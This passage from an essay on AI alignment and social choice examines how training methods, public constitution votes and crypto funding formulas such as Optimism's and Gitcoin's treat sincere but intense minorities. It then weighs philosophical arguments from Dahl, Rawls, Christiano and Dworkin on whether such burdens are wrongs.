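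The limits in the mourner's case are 51%, 49% and 10%, which add up to 110%. The chatbot would therefore imitate the parent at once 46% of the time, give the warning 45% of the time and refuse 9% of the time. The opponents of imitation could raise their 9% to 10% by falsely claiming to prefer immediate imitation to the warning, but no false ranking would get them more.

Kim and colleagues tested the new method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Standard training picked movies that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but at least one group's favorite had no chance of being picked. Under the new method, every group's favorite got at least 49% of its proportional share on average, but people preferred the picks to a random movie 60% of the time. A single group that misreported its preferences could raise its favorite's chance of being picked by an average of 6 percentage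 points under standard training and by less than 0.1 points under one version of the new method.

The gains were less consistent in training a small language model. On questions about favorite colors, the worst-served group got 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under a standard method. The figures were 50% and 38% on questions about writing style, and 14% and 13% on questions about the reader's expertise. These tests used simulated people or another AI's judgments instead of human annotators.

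A proportional share depends on how many people rank an option first, so people who oppose chatbots imitating the dead get 9% of the answers whether they are devout or mildly uneasy. That share is of little use to them if they are inflexible, because a chatbot that refuses one mourner in eleven still imitates the dead for the other ten. If 1% of annotators want heretics punished, the rule also reserves about 1% of the answers for them, unless another rule removes that option.

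### Strategy-proof training and limits on harm

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) connects AI training to the random dictator rule. Under the paper's assumptions, a model that reproduces the annotators' choice frequencies has the same average effect on each person as one that answers every question by picking an annotator at random and copying their choice. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, none can gain by lying.

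They also prove that this protection can greatly reduce total welfare. The worst case is when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. Suppose one person in 100 would lose 1,000 units from an answer that gives each of the others 1 unit. The random draw picks the majority's answer 99% of the time, even though the total loss is about ten times the total gain.

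Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this pattern did not generally arise in four sets of real choices, about donated kidneys, donated food, unavoidable car crashes and chatbot answers. That is only mildly reassuring, because they inferred how much people cared from how consistently they chose. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people will almost always pick an answer without a spelling mistake, and will do the same for an answer without dangerous medical advice. A mild preference can therefore be as consistent as an intense one, so the data could include an intense minority that this method would not detect.

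Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider maximizing total welfare provided nobody falls below a set floor. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, both standard training and maximizing the total without a floor left some worse off than a model that answered at random. Adding a floor prevented this but lowered the average somewhat, mostly because of a few people whose preferences clashed with everyone else's.

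Such a floor could protect a sincerely intense minority of any size. Suppose no one may do worse than under random answers, and one annotator cares only that chatbots refuse to imitate the dead. The chatbot must then refuse at least half the time, even if the other 2,386 annotators disagree. But someone who only pretends to care about nothing else gets the same guarantee, and so does a lone fanatic who cares only about having heretics punished. Lowering the floor would weaken all three guarantees.

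### Public votes on a chatbot's principles

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to help write a chatbot's principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on statements about how an AI should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and add their own.

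Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. The organizers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which gave them 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. This bar was much higher than a majority, since a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule.

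Multiplying the shares is meant to protect a small group from the majority. It helps the group block other statements but doesn't help it get its own adopted. If 10% of participants want the AI to observe a weekly day of rest and nobody else does, a statement proposing it scores about 0.01 at most.

Even the power to block a statement depends on how the software groups participants. Suppose 10% of participants reject a statement that everyone else supports. If they are spread evenly across both groups, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. If they all belong to the smaller group, and that group makes up 35% of participants, roughly as it did here, the statement scores 0.71 and fails.

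Huang and colleagues report a median score of 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell short of the cutoff. Participants could not show how much they cared, so it is impossible to tell whether any rejected statement had passionate supporters. The screening admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. That gave cleaner answers, but a community that avoids AI on principle would have had little chance to take part.

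Two otherwise identical models, one trained on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's, performed about equally well on most tests. The public's model matched the opinions of every American political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because that model more often declined to give an opinion, which fits principles that both groups could accept.

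### Optimism's changing voting rules

Optimism, a blockchain organization, rewards projects for work they have already done. Selected voters called badgeholders decide how much each project gets. Yu and colleagues report that the first round used quadratic voting, the second used the mean of the badgeholders' figures, and the third and fourth used versions of the median.

Yu and colleagues give the theoretical case for each rule. Quadratic voting lets people show intensity while limiting concentrated power, and the mean is simple and counts every vote. The median resists outliers but discards information about intensity. Optimism's third round also required a quorum, and its fourth set minimum and maximum amounts. Yu and colleagues suggest that Optimism may have added these limits to stop attacks.

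The attack of most concern under the mean and the median is a "phantom vote", a tiny amount from someone who would otherwise have left the project blank. Suppose 20 of 133 badgeholders think a project is vital and give it 10,000 tokens each, while the other 113 leave it blank. If blanks are not counted and 21 of those 113 give it almost nothing instead, the median falls from 10,000 tokens to almost nothing and the mean falls by about half.

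| Rule | Before the phantom votes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, blanks count as zero | 1,504 | 1,504 |
| Mean, blanks ignored | 10,000 | 4,878 |
| Median, blanks count as zero | 0 | 0 |
| Median, blanks ignored | 10,000 | Almost 0 |

*Tokens for the project, before Optimism scales all projects to fit its budget.*

If blanks count as zero, the median gives a project nothing unless about half of the badgeholders support it. If blanks are ignored, a few enthusiasts can set the figure, but a slightly larger number of opponents can pull it down to almost nothing. A badgeholder who gives a project almost nothing may sincerely think it is worthless, but that ballot looks just like an attack.

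Yu and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. When supporters of different projects worked together, the allocation changed enormously under the mean and the median but very little under quadratic voting. However, the comparison is uneven because the simulated supporters used different strategies. Under the mean and the median, they gave almost nothing to projects outside their group, while under quadratic voting they split their votes among the cooperating projects. The voters' preferences were also simulated, and the paper reports no attacks by actual badgeholders.

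The paper, which the Optimism Foundation partly funded, tentatively recommends a return to quadratic voting. Pairs of voters can still gain by agreeing to support each other's projects, so the paper suggests rotating the voters to give them less reason to keep such agreements. Rotation would do little to prevent these agreements within a congregation, because its members will go on dealing with each other no matter who is voting.

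### Discounting people who give alike

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, adds subsidies to people's donations. Its original formula, quadratic funding, sums the square roots of a project's donations and squares the total. If four people give $1 each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16, of which $12 is subsidy. If one person gives $4, there is no subsidy. Gitcoin then scales all the subsidies to fit its budget.

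Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight volunteers who had managed funding rounds. Six complained that the formula gave too much to the most popular projects. Miller and colleagues attribute this to the formula's assumption that donors think only of themselves. In their example, one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one, but that person has many friends who donate to the second project for their friend's sake. If there are enough of these friends, the second project receives the entire subsidy.

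None of the friends is lying, but Miller and colleagues discount their support because they measure welfare by what each person gains personally, and the friends gain nothing. The same measure gives a reason to discount donations from a congregation whose members give for each other's sake, however sincere they are.

Their replacement, connection-oriented quadratic funding, rewards agreement between different social groups. For each pair of groups g and h, it adds

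√(S<sub>g</sub> × S<sub>h</sub>)

to the project's subsidy. S<sub>g</sub> is the total given to the project by people who belong to g but not h, with each donation multiplied by the strength of that person's membership in g. S<sub>h</sub> is the reverse. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order.

Gitcoin had little information about who knew whom, so it treats everyone who donates to the same project as a group. The strength of a person's membership is the share of their donations that goes to that project.

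| Their other donations | Old subsidy | New subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12 | $0 |
| $1 each to the same school | $12 | $0 |
| Two give $1 to a school, two give $1 to a clinic | $12 | $2 |
| $1 each to four different projects | $12 | $6 |

*Subsidies for the day-of-rest project, before scaling.*

In the last row, half of each person's money went to their other project, so each person counts for 50 cents in that other project's group. Each pair of groups adds √(0.5 × 0.5) = $0.50, and counting each pair twice gives twelve pairs. The group of people who gave to the day of rest adds nothing, because it includes all of the project's donors.

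A close religious community would therefore look just like a colluding bloc. If its members all support the same causes of their own and no others, their donations attract no subsidy. Colluders who know the formula can raise the subsidy from nothing to $1.09 if each of the four gives 10 cents to a different decoy project. An honest community that gives only to what it believes in would not think of doing this.

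Miller and colleagues suggest that the same idea could extend to quadratic voting. Suppose 100 members of a congregation each spend 100 credits on their day of rest, and nobody else supports it. Ordinary quadratic voting gives them 1,000 votes. If the new formula treats the congregation as one group, they get 100, the same as one person spending 10,000 credits. That is the right result for one person with 100 fake accounts, but a real congregation loses nine-tenths of its votes.

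Gitcoin ran 38 rounds after introducing the formula, and 32 of them used it or a blend of it with the old one. Those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight managers thought the formula distributed money better. But one said that donors who independently reached the same conclusion after watching projects deliver over several rounds "start getting penalized". The manager said this had already happened.

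In simulations with 25 people in five groups, the new formula produced more welfare than the old one, even when the groups did not reflect whom people cared about. However, the simulations covered a single project with unlimited subsidies, so they did not test what happens when communities compete for a fixed budget. The welfare measure also left out people's concern for each other, so a community's loss counted only if its members lost something personally. One of the researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin during part of the project. To reduce bias, the team did not interview donors or people seeking grants, so it did not hear from those who lost money.

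### Finding out who was sincere

These cases show that defenses against exaggeration and collusion are already in use, including on Gitcoin and Optimism, where money is at stake. The formulas can be used to calculate whom each defense would discount, but it is much harder to tell whether those people were sincere. The only direct evidence in these studies is the manager's remark about penalized donors, which is one person's impression.

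Gitcoin's records could provide better evidence, because researchers could check whether donors kept giving to a project after the new formula cut its subsidy. Donors who mainly wanted to attract the subsidy would have more reason to stop than those who believed in the project, although some sincere donors might also move their money to where it did more good. AI developers have no comparable record, because annotators give up nothing when they pick one answer over another.

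## Moral arguments: whether a burden on the sincere is a wrong

People often lose votes, money and arguments without being wronged, so even a perfect record of who was sincere would not show whether a congregation had a moral complaint about having its claims discounted. Whether a rule wrongs the people it burdens depends on what the parties to a bargain are owed, and philosophers disagree about that.

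### Should caring more count for more?

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and cares enormously about staying in to talk. They write that some theorists would let him have his way even if the other three all preferred the same alternative.

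The political scientist Robert Dahl asked the same question about whole countries in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He thought that probably nobody would defend majority rule in every case where a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a bare minority strongly prefers another. The argument is roughly that a decision should serve the people it binds as well as it can, and those who care more about the result lose more when it goes against them. A fair procedure therefore gives their wishes more weight, and a rule that removes this weight wrongs them if their feelings are real.

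Dahl did not defend this on moral grounds. Kendall and Carey complain that he appealed only to stability, and Morgan, in a reply to the book, accused him of refusing to wrestle with the ethical issues. Stability is a weak basis for a claim against a powerful AI, because a government needs the cooperation of the people it overrules, but an AI that could run a society might not. An appeal to stability would also give more protection to groups likely to riot than to a congregation that would suffer in silence.

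Caring about a result is also different from having a stake in it. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, holds that an equal say is inherently just where people have roughly equal stakes, because their fundamental interests depend on the decisions to about the same degree. A natural extension is that people with more at stake in one matter should have more say over it. In its own town, the devout community has both strong feelings about its day of rest and a large stake in it. Vegans' own lives barely change when other people eat meat, and the animals have most of the stake. Mourners have more at stake in AI imitations of the dead than the people who want to forbid them, and heretics have far more at stake than the people who want to punish them. If stakes justify extra weight, the devout community gains, vegans gain only as stand-ins for animals, and the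 people who want to forbid imitations or punish heretics lose.

Another of Christiano's arguments concerns groups that lose every vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a group can be oppressed even if the majority means well, because the two sides never agree on what good treatment is. Everyone can see that society keeps setting back the group's fundamental interests, so society is publicly treating its members as inferiors. Society's decisions then lose some or all of their authority over those members. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, similarly argues that majoritarians overlook the power that comes from sheer numbers.

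This argument doesn't require giving strong feelings extra weight, but it does require a way to count losses. Suppose the devout community agrees with its neighbors about the power line and loses only on the day of rest. It has won one of two votes, but if it put 90 of its 100 points on the day of rest, it has won only 10% of what it cares about. Since the argument is about fundamental interests, 10% seems the better measure. Vegans and the opponents of imitation could make a similar case. People who want heretics punished also always lose, but they can't appeal to public equality to demand that society torture some of its members.

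Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on Dahl's book, reports that he concluded no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem of intensity. But ordinary politics gives intense groups some informal help. Hill argues in *Frustrated Majorities* that candidates sometimes side with an intense minority because they can be surer of winning its votes. Krouse's *Polyarchy & Participation* (1982) recounts that Dahl himself thought American politics gave "any active and legitimate group" a good chance of an effective hearing. An AI that replaced campaigning and lobbying with a median of people's reports would remove this help. The median rule might look no harsher than majority voting and still leave intense minorities worse off than they are in a democracy today.

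### Is an equal share enough?

A different view is that everyone has an equal claim to shape common decisions, however strongly they feel. Someone who receives an equal share of influence and may use it as they like has therefore received what they are due. They have no complaint if using most of it on one conviction leaves them little for other matters.

Yudkowsky argues that vegans should use some of their negotiating strength to protect animals. If a vegan instead asks the AI's builders to write the protection in beforehand, he replies on Arbital that the builders have "no particular reason to listen to you rather than Alice", who may want something else written in. If vegans got their wish without using any negotiating strength, everyone else would still have to use some to get theirs.

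John Rawls agreed that strong feelings earn no extra weight when justice is at stake. He judged a procedure by "the justice of its likely results" (quoted in Estlund, *One Person, at Least One Vote?*). But he did not think an equal share of influence was enough. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he objects to treating religion and morality as "mere preferences". He allows limits on basic liberties, including liberty of conscience, only for the sake of liberty itself, and any unequal liberty must be acceptable to those who have less.

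On this view, members of the devout community should not have to give anything up to keep their own day of rest, because it should never have been up for negotiation. Whether the rest of the town must also go quiet is a question for ordinary politics. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore more convincing when applied to demands that bind other people than to a believer's own practice.

An equal share is also harder to define than it sounds. Christiano (1990), in *Political Equality*, imagines five people in a train compartment. Four want no smoking and one wants to smoke. Three want no radio and two want it on. Separate votes would ban both. But the two radio lovers would put up with smoke to have the radio on, and the smoker would put up with the radio to smoke, so three of the five prefer having both to having neither.

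Christiano argues that if equality is about people's whole lives, a fully equal procedure would have to settle every issue as one package. He considers this impossible because nobody can know in advance which issues will arise or what they will think about them. Even a package vote can fail to produce a winner, as in the train example, where every combination loses to another.

An AI that could extrapolate people's volitions might come much closer to such a procedure than any parliament could. Equality would then be a reason to count intensity. A devout community that objects to taking a separate median on each issue is asking only to use its own share of influence on the issues it cares about most.

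Quadratic voting is a harder case. People with equal credits can cast unequal numbers of votes, because credits buy fewer votes when they are all put on one issue than when they are spread across several. The idea of an equal share doesn't settle whether credits or votes should be equal. It also doesn't deal with the punishers, who could spend as many credits on punishment as others could spend on parks.

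### Convictions that nobody chose

Believers may reply that equal shares are fair for tastes but not for convictions. Someone with a taste for expensive wine could learn to like beer, but a believer cannot simply decide to stop believing. If a conviction is more like a disability than a taste, other people should help bear the burden.

The political theorist Peter Jones answered in 1994 that people should normally bear the consequences of their own beliefs, whether or not they chose them. Someone who cannot walk may wish they could, but believers don't usually wish to be rid of a belief they consider true, and they might resent being offered compensation for it. It is also hard to explain why people who think the belief is false should compensate them for it.

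Rawls gives an example that supports part of this answer. He imagines two people with different beliefs and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view. Although both would later accept their new beliefs sincerely, he holds that nobody may put them through it against their will. An AI might find it easier to change a person's conviction than to accommodate it, but by this reasoning it may not do so against their will. If a belief belongs to its holder so firmly that no one may remove it, it makes some sense to hold that person responsible for the burdens it creates.

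Responsibility has limits, though. Jones distinguishes burdens that are part of a belief from burdens that arise from how other people arrange things. The devout community's members should accept that a day without AI is less convenient. But if the town made AI the only way to call an ambulance, the danger they faced that day would come from the town's choice as well as their own faith.

Whether someone chose a conviction is a poor test of whether they should get extra help. Children raised by a movement to be unbending had less choice in their convictions than adult converts did. If unchosen convictions earned extra help, the movement would gain more by indoctrinating children than by persuading adults.

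### When a uniform rule falls on one kind of believer

An influence cap treats identical reports identically, but its burden falls mainly on people who care about one matter far more than the rest or who cannot use a partial result. Members of strict religious communities may often be such people. The cap is arguably unfair because neutral wording does not excuse a burden that falls mainly on one kind of believer. On this view, whoever imposes the cap owes those believers a justification, and the cap wrongs them if there is none.

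In 2001, the philosopher Brian Barry argued that a law isn't unfair just because it affects people unequally. Almost every law burdens some people more than others. Speed limits bother people who like to drive fast, and drunk-driving laws don't bother people who never drink. Barry thought people were owed an equal set of opportunities. A belief may stop someone from using an opportunity, but the opportunity is still there. He was also skeptical of exemptions, arguing that the case for a law is usually either strong enough to apply it to everyone or too weak to justify having the law.

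Barry is right that a rule's unequal effects prove little by themselves, since a rule against punishing heretics also burdens only the believers who want to punish them. His doubts about exemptions are less convincing here, because a rule against exaggeration can work even if it spares a few people.

Jonathan Quong, another political philosopher, defended some exemptions in 2006 by considering opportunities in combination. Most people can both hold a job and practice their religion, but someone whose holy day falls on a working day may have to choose. An exemption lets that person do both, as most people already can.

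Quong's reasoning supports a right for the devout community to stop using AI for a day without losing access to work, school or medicine, but not a right to make the neighbors stop too. It would also protect a vegan who needs a suitable meal in a hospital, or a nurse who refuses to switch on an imitation of a patient's late husband. It gives neither of them control over what others eat or whom they talk to.

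One way to judge whether a rule that still burdens sincere believers is justified is to ask whether they could accept it, knowing what pretenders would do without it. Rawls's requirement that unequal liberty be acceptable to those with less suggests this test, though his requirement applies to basic liberties, not to influence over a bargain.

The devout community had good reason to accept the fee on claims to the town's only special day, even though it had to pay the fee itself. The fee kept pretenders away and left the community far better off than free claims did.

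The limit of half a pie fails because it leaves the sincere party with a share they cannot use and protects the other party no better than a coin flip would. This objection is weaker if the sincere party refuses to gamble, because the coin flip is then no use to them either.

It is less clear whether the proposal to extend Gitcoin's donation formula to voting would wrong a close congregation, which could lose most of its votes. If the aim is to stop fake accounts, the congregation can fairly ask the designer to check identities instead. Identity checks won't stop real people from colluding, so a designer with that aim needs evidence that collusion is common enough to justify the congregation's loss.

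### Wishes about other people

All these arguments assume that a group's wish deserves a hearing if it is sincere, but the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1977 that some wishes deserve no weight. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own life, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their wish would give swimmers extra weight because others admire them, and the same approach would give less weight to people whom others despise. Dworkin concluded that treating everyone as equals means leaving external preferences out. Gitcoin's reason for discounting people who donate for a friend's sake is similar.

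Sincerity makes no difference to this argument. As Rawls observes, people who act unjustly often believe they are serving a higher cause. The wish to punish heretics is an external preference, so the argument gives it no weight, and there is no need to prove that the punishers are lying or confused.

But most of what the vegans want is also external, as is the demand to ban imitations of the dead. According to an unsigned comment on Arbital, people's wishes about the world beyond their own lives are the really important ones from an altruistic point of view. An AI that ignored such wishes would consider what everyone wanted for themselves but not what they thought was right.

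A defender of Dworkin could reply that animals should count directly rather than through the people who care about them, but the plan on Arbital doesn't count them directly. Yudkowsky leaves animals out of the extrapolation partly because including them might be a mistake and their extrapolated wishes might be alarming. He adds that they aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry at people who try to take over the world. He leaves out the dead for similar reasons, noting that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

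Vegans and opponents of imitating the dead speak for beings who have no share in the bargaining. If the AI ignored external wishes, which concern the treatment of others, nobody would speak for these beings. That is a good reason to count such wishes, and a stronger one for animals, which can suffer, than for the dead. The living can also ask the AI not to imitate them after they die, which is a wish about themselves. But opponents of imitation would forbid it even for people who had asked to be imitated.

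The case for Dworkin's filter also depends on the procedure's purpose. Christiano notes in *Political Equality* that getting ice cream benefits me in a way that seeing someone else treated fairly does not. If the AI is adding up benefits, it has a reason to ignore wishes about others. But Christiano regards votes as equal resources for influencing common decisions. On that view, people may use their votes for whatever they think right, so vegans would keep the votes they use on behalf of animals.

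The punishers would keep their votes too, so protection for heretics has to come from limits on outcomes. In his reply to critics, Christiano argues that a democratic decision has no authority if it clearly violates the core of people's democratic or liberal rights. Torturing heretics would violate that core however many people voted for it, but protecting animals would not. It is less clear whether a ban on imitating the dead would, since a mourner could claim a right to private conversation. Limiting outcomes in this way avoids a difficulty in Cederborg's modified rule, which requires the AI to decide which wishes show real concern for the people they affect.

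A designer who still wanted to filter wishes could ask whether each group would be satisfied if the people affected lost nothing. Vegans would be satisfied if everyone else enjoyed a substitute for meat just as much. The opponents of imitation would be satisfied if mourners found comfort some other way. The punishers would not be satisfied, because they want the heretics to lose something. However, this test would also exclude the common wish that murderers suffer for what they did, and many people would not accept that.

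### A prohibition is not a quantity

Even if a bargain gives people with absolute convictions most of what they asked for, some of them will still object that it assigns a value to a prohibition and weighs it against other things. The deontologist argues that any such value, however large, misrepresents the claim, and that it wrongs people to settle their deepest convictions on terms that misstate them.

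Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, illustrate the deontologist's concern. They propose that an AI should approximate the agreements people would reach under ideal conditions, and one of their measures of the ideal is the product that the Nash solution maximizes. On this account, simple rules are useful because they store the results of earlier bargains, so the AI doesn't have to work out new ones. But someone who says "never torture" thinks the rule held before anyone negotiated and would hold even if everybody gained by breaking it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that some moral views reject putting numbers on well-being, and they think much of their framework could work without such numbers.

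Kendall and Carey object to a similar oversimplification in political science. They describe a man who longs to abandon his family but goes home to them out of duty. They argue that saying he "prefers" to go home loses a distinction that ordinary language preserves.

Nash bargaining can produce the same result as a prohibition, but only in some cases. Suppose a deontologist scores every future without the forbidden act at 1 and every other future at 0, and the disagreement point is also worth 0 to them. If lotteries are impossible and some permitted future leaves everyone better off than no deal, the Nash solution will never allow the act, because the product of the parties' gains would be zero. If the AI can use lotteries, it may allow the act with some probability, and in the simplest case of two parties with opposed wishes, it would toss a fair coin. But a deontologist who wants nobody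 tortured does not get half of what they want when the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to torture someone.

The best reply is that using a procedure to settle a disagreement doesn't imply a judgment about which side is right. A voter who thinks a war is mass murder and a neighbor who thinks it is too expensive each get one vote, but that doesn't imply their objections are alike. An AI also cannot treat every prohibition as absolute, because prohibitions conflict. One family may believe that no machine may ever speak as the dead, while another believes it has a sacred duty to let its ancestors speak through a machine. The AI cannot obey both, and however it chooses, it will disappoint someone who considered the matter non-negotiable.

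This answers the charge that a bargain must misstate the claim, but bargaining can still harm those who take part. Suppose an AI negotiating for a vegan drops its opposition to one slaughterhouse in return for closing two others. If the vegan believes they must never consent to killing, the AI has consented for them. A designer could avoid this by letting people forbid such trades in their name and keep their remaining influence. People who chose to do this would probably win less.

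A prohibition may also be correct. If animals have a right not to be killed, a bargain that permits killing them wrongs the animals, even if it treats every vegan fairly. The devout community's case is easier, because a rule against working on a holy day binds only those who accept it, and an exemption can let them follow it fully.

### Which mistake is worse?

Any rule that cannot tell sincere people from pretenders will burden some sincere people, reward some pretenders, or both. Which mistake is worse depends heavily on who would have to comply with the claim.

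Suppose that points can be compared between people. A believer gains 90 points from a personal exemption, a pretender gains 10, and each exemption leaves other people 20 points worse off. Exempting a believer produces a net gain of 70 points, and exempting a pretender produces a net loss of 10. Granting exemptions is worthwhile if more than one claimant in eight is sincere.

Suppose 100 people in a town of 500 ask for a quiet day that would bind everyone. Each of the other 400 would lose 10 points. The day would produce a net gain of 5,000 points if the group is sincere and a net loss of 3,000 if it is pretending.

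| | One personal exemption | Quiet day for the whole town |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the claim is sincere | 90 | 9,000 |
| Gain if it is false | 10 | 1,000 |
| Cost to everyone else | 20 | 4,000 |
| Chance of sincerity needed to grant it | 12.5% | 37.5% |

If each of the other residents lost 25 points instead of 10, their total loss would be 10,000 points, and the town should refuse the group even if it knew the group was sincere. The punishers are in the same position as that group, and perhaps so are the people who would silence every imitation on Earth.

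The points don't measure everything at stake, since being made to act against one's conscience seems worse than losing a convenience worth the same number of points. This favors generosity toward personal claims. How a rule makes its mistakes also matters, because a panel that rejects a sincere believer accuses them of lying, and using a median avoids that accusation.

On the other hand, granting exemptions generously attracts pretenders. Ten sincere believers would justify the exemption if there were up to 70 pretenders, but not if there were 700. Pretenders can also harm sincere believers directly, as the nine invented claims to a special day did.

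Permanence alone does not change these thresholds. If an AI's decision lasted a thousand times as long, both mistakes would do a thousand times as much harm, and the town should still grant the quiet day if the chance of sincerity exceeded 37.5%. The thresholds would change if people could otherwise have corrected one mistake more easily than the other.

People can usually correct both to some extent. In Germany, objectors could go to court if a committee rejected them, and Christiano points out that voters can revise decisions when they learn more. A permanent decision by an AI would rule out such corrections. A group that lost once would have lost for good, so it could complain of being a persistent minority after a single defeat.

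If the AI leaves room for later changes, protecting an insincere community is often a safer mistake than failing to protect a sincere one. People can withdraw a privilege from pretenders after discovering the fraud, but a community that has lost its holy day for two generations may have nobody left who remembers how to keep it. This reasoning fails if the false claim wins something irrevocable, such as a permanent share of the future.

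Caution also favors the status quo. Christiano observes that rules requiring more than a simple majority for change give an advantage to people who like things as they are. Requiring the AI to avoid irreversible steps would create much the same bias as requiring it to do nothing when talks fail, and vegans would again do badly.

Permanence also makes it more dangerous to give sincere people power over others. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own values and condemning later generations to glorious deaths in battle. The Greeks would have been sincere. An AI could reduce this danger by permanently guaranteeing people's freedom to live by their own convictions while keeping rules that bind others open to revision. Vegans could still object that this guarantee puts protecting people's consciences ahead of protecting animals.
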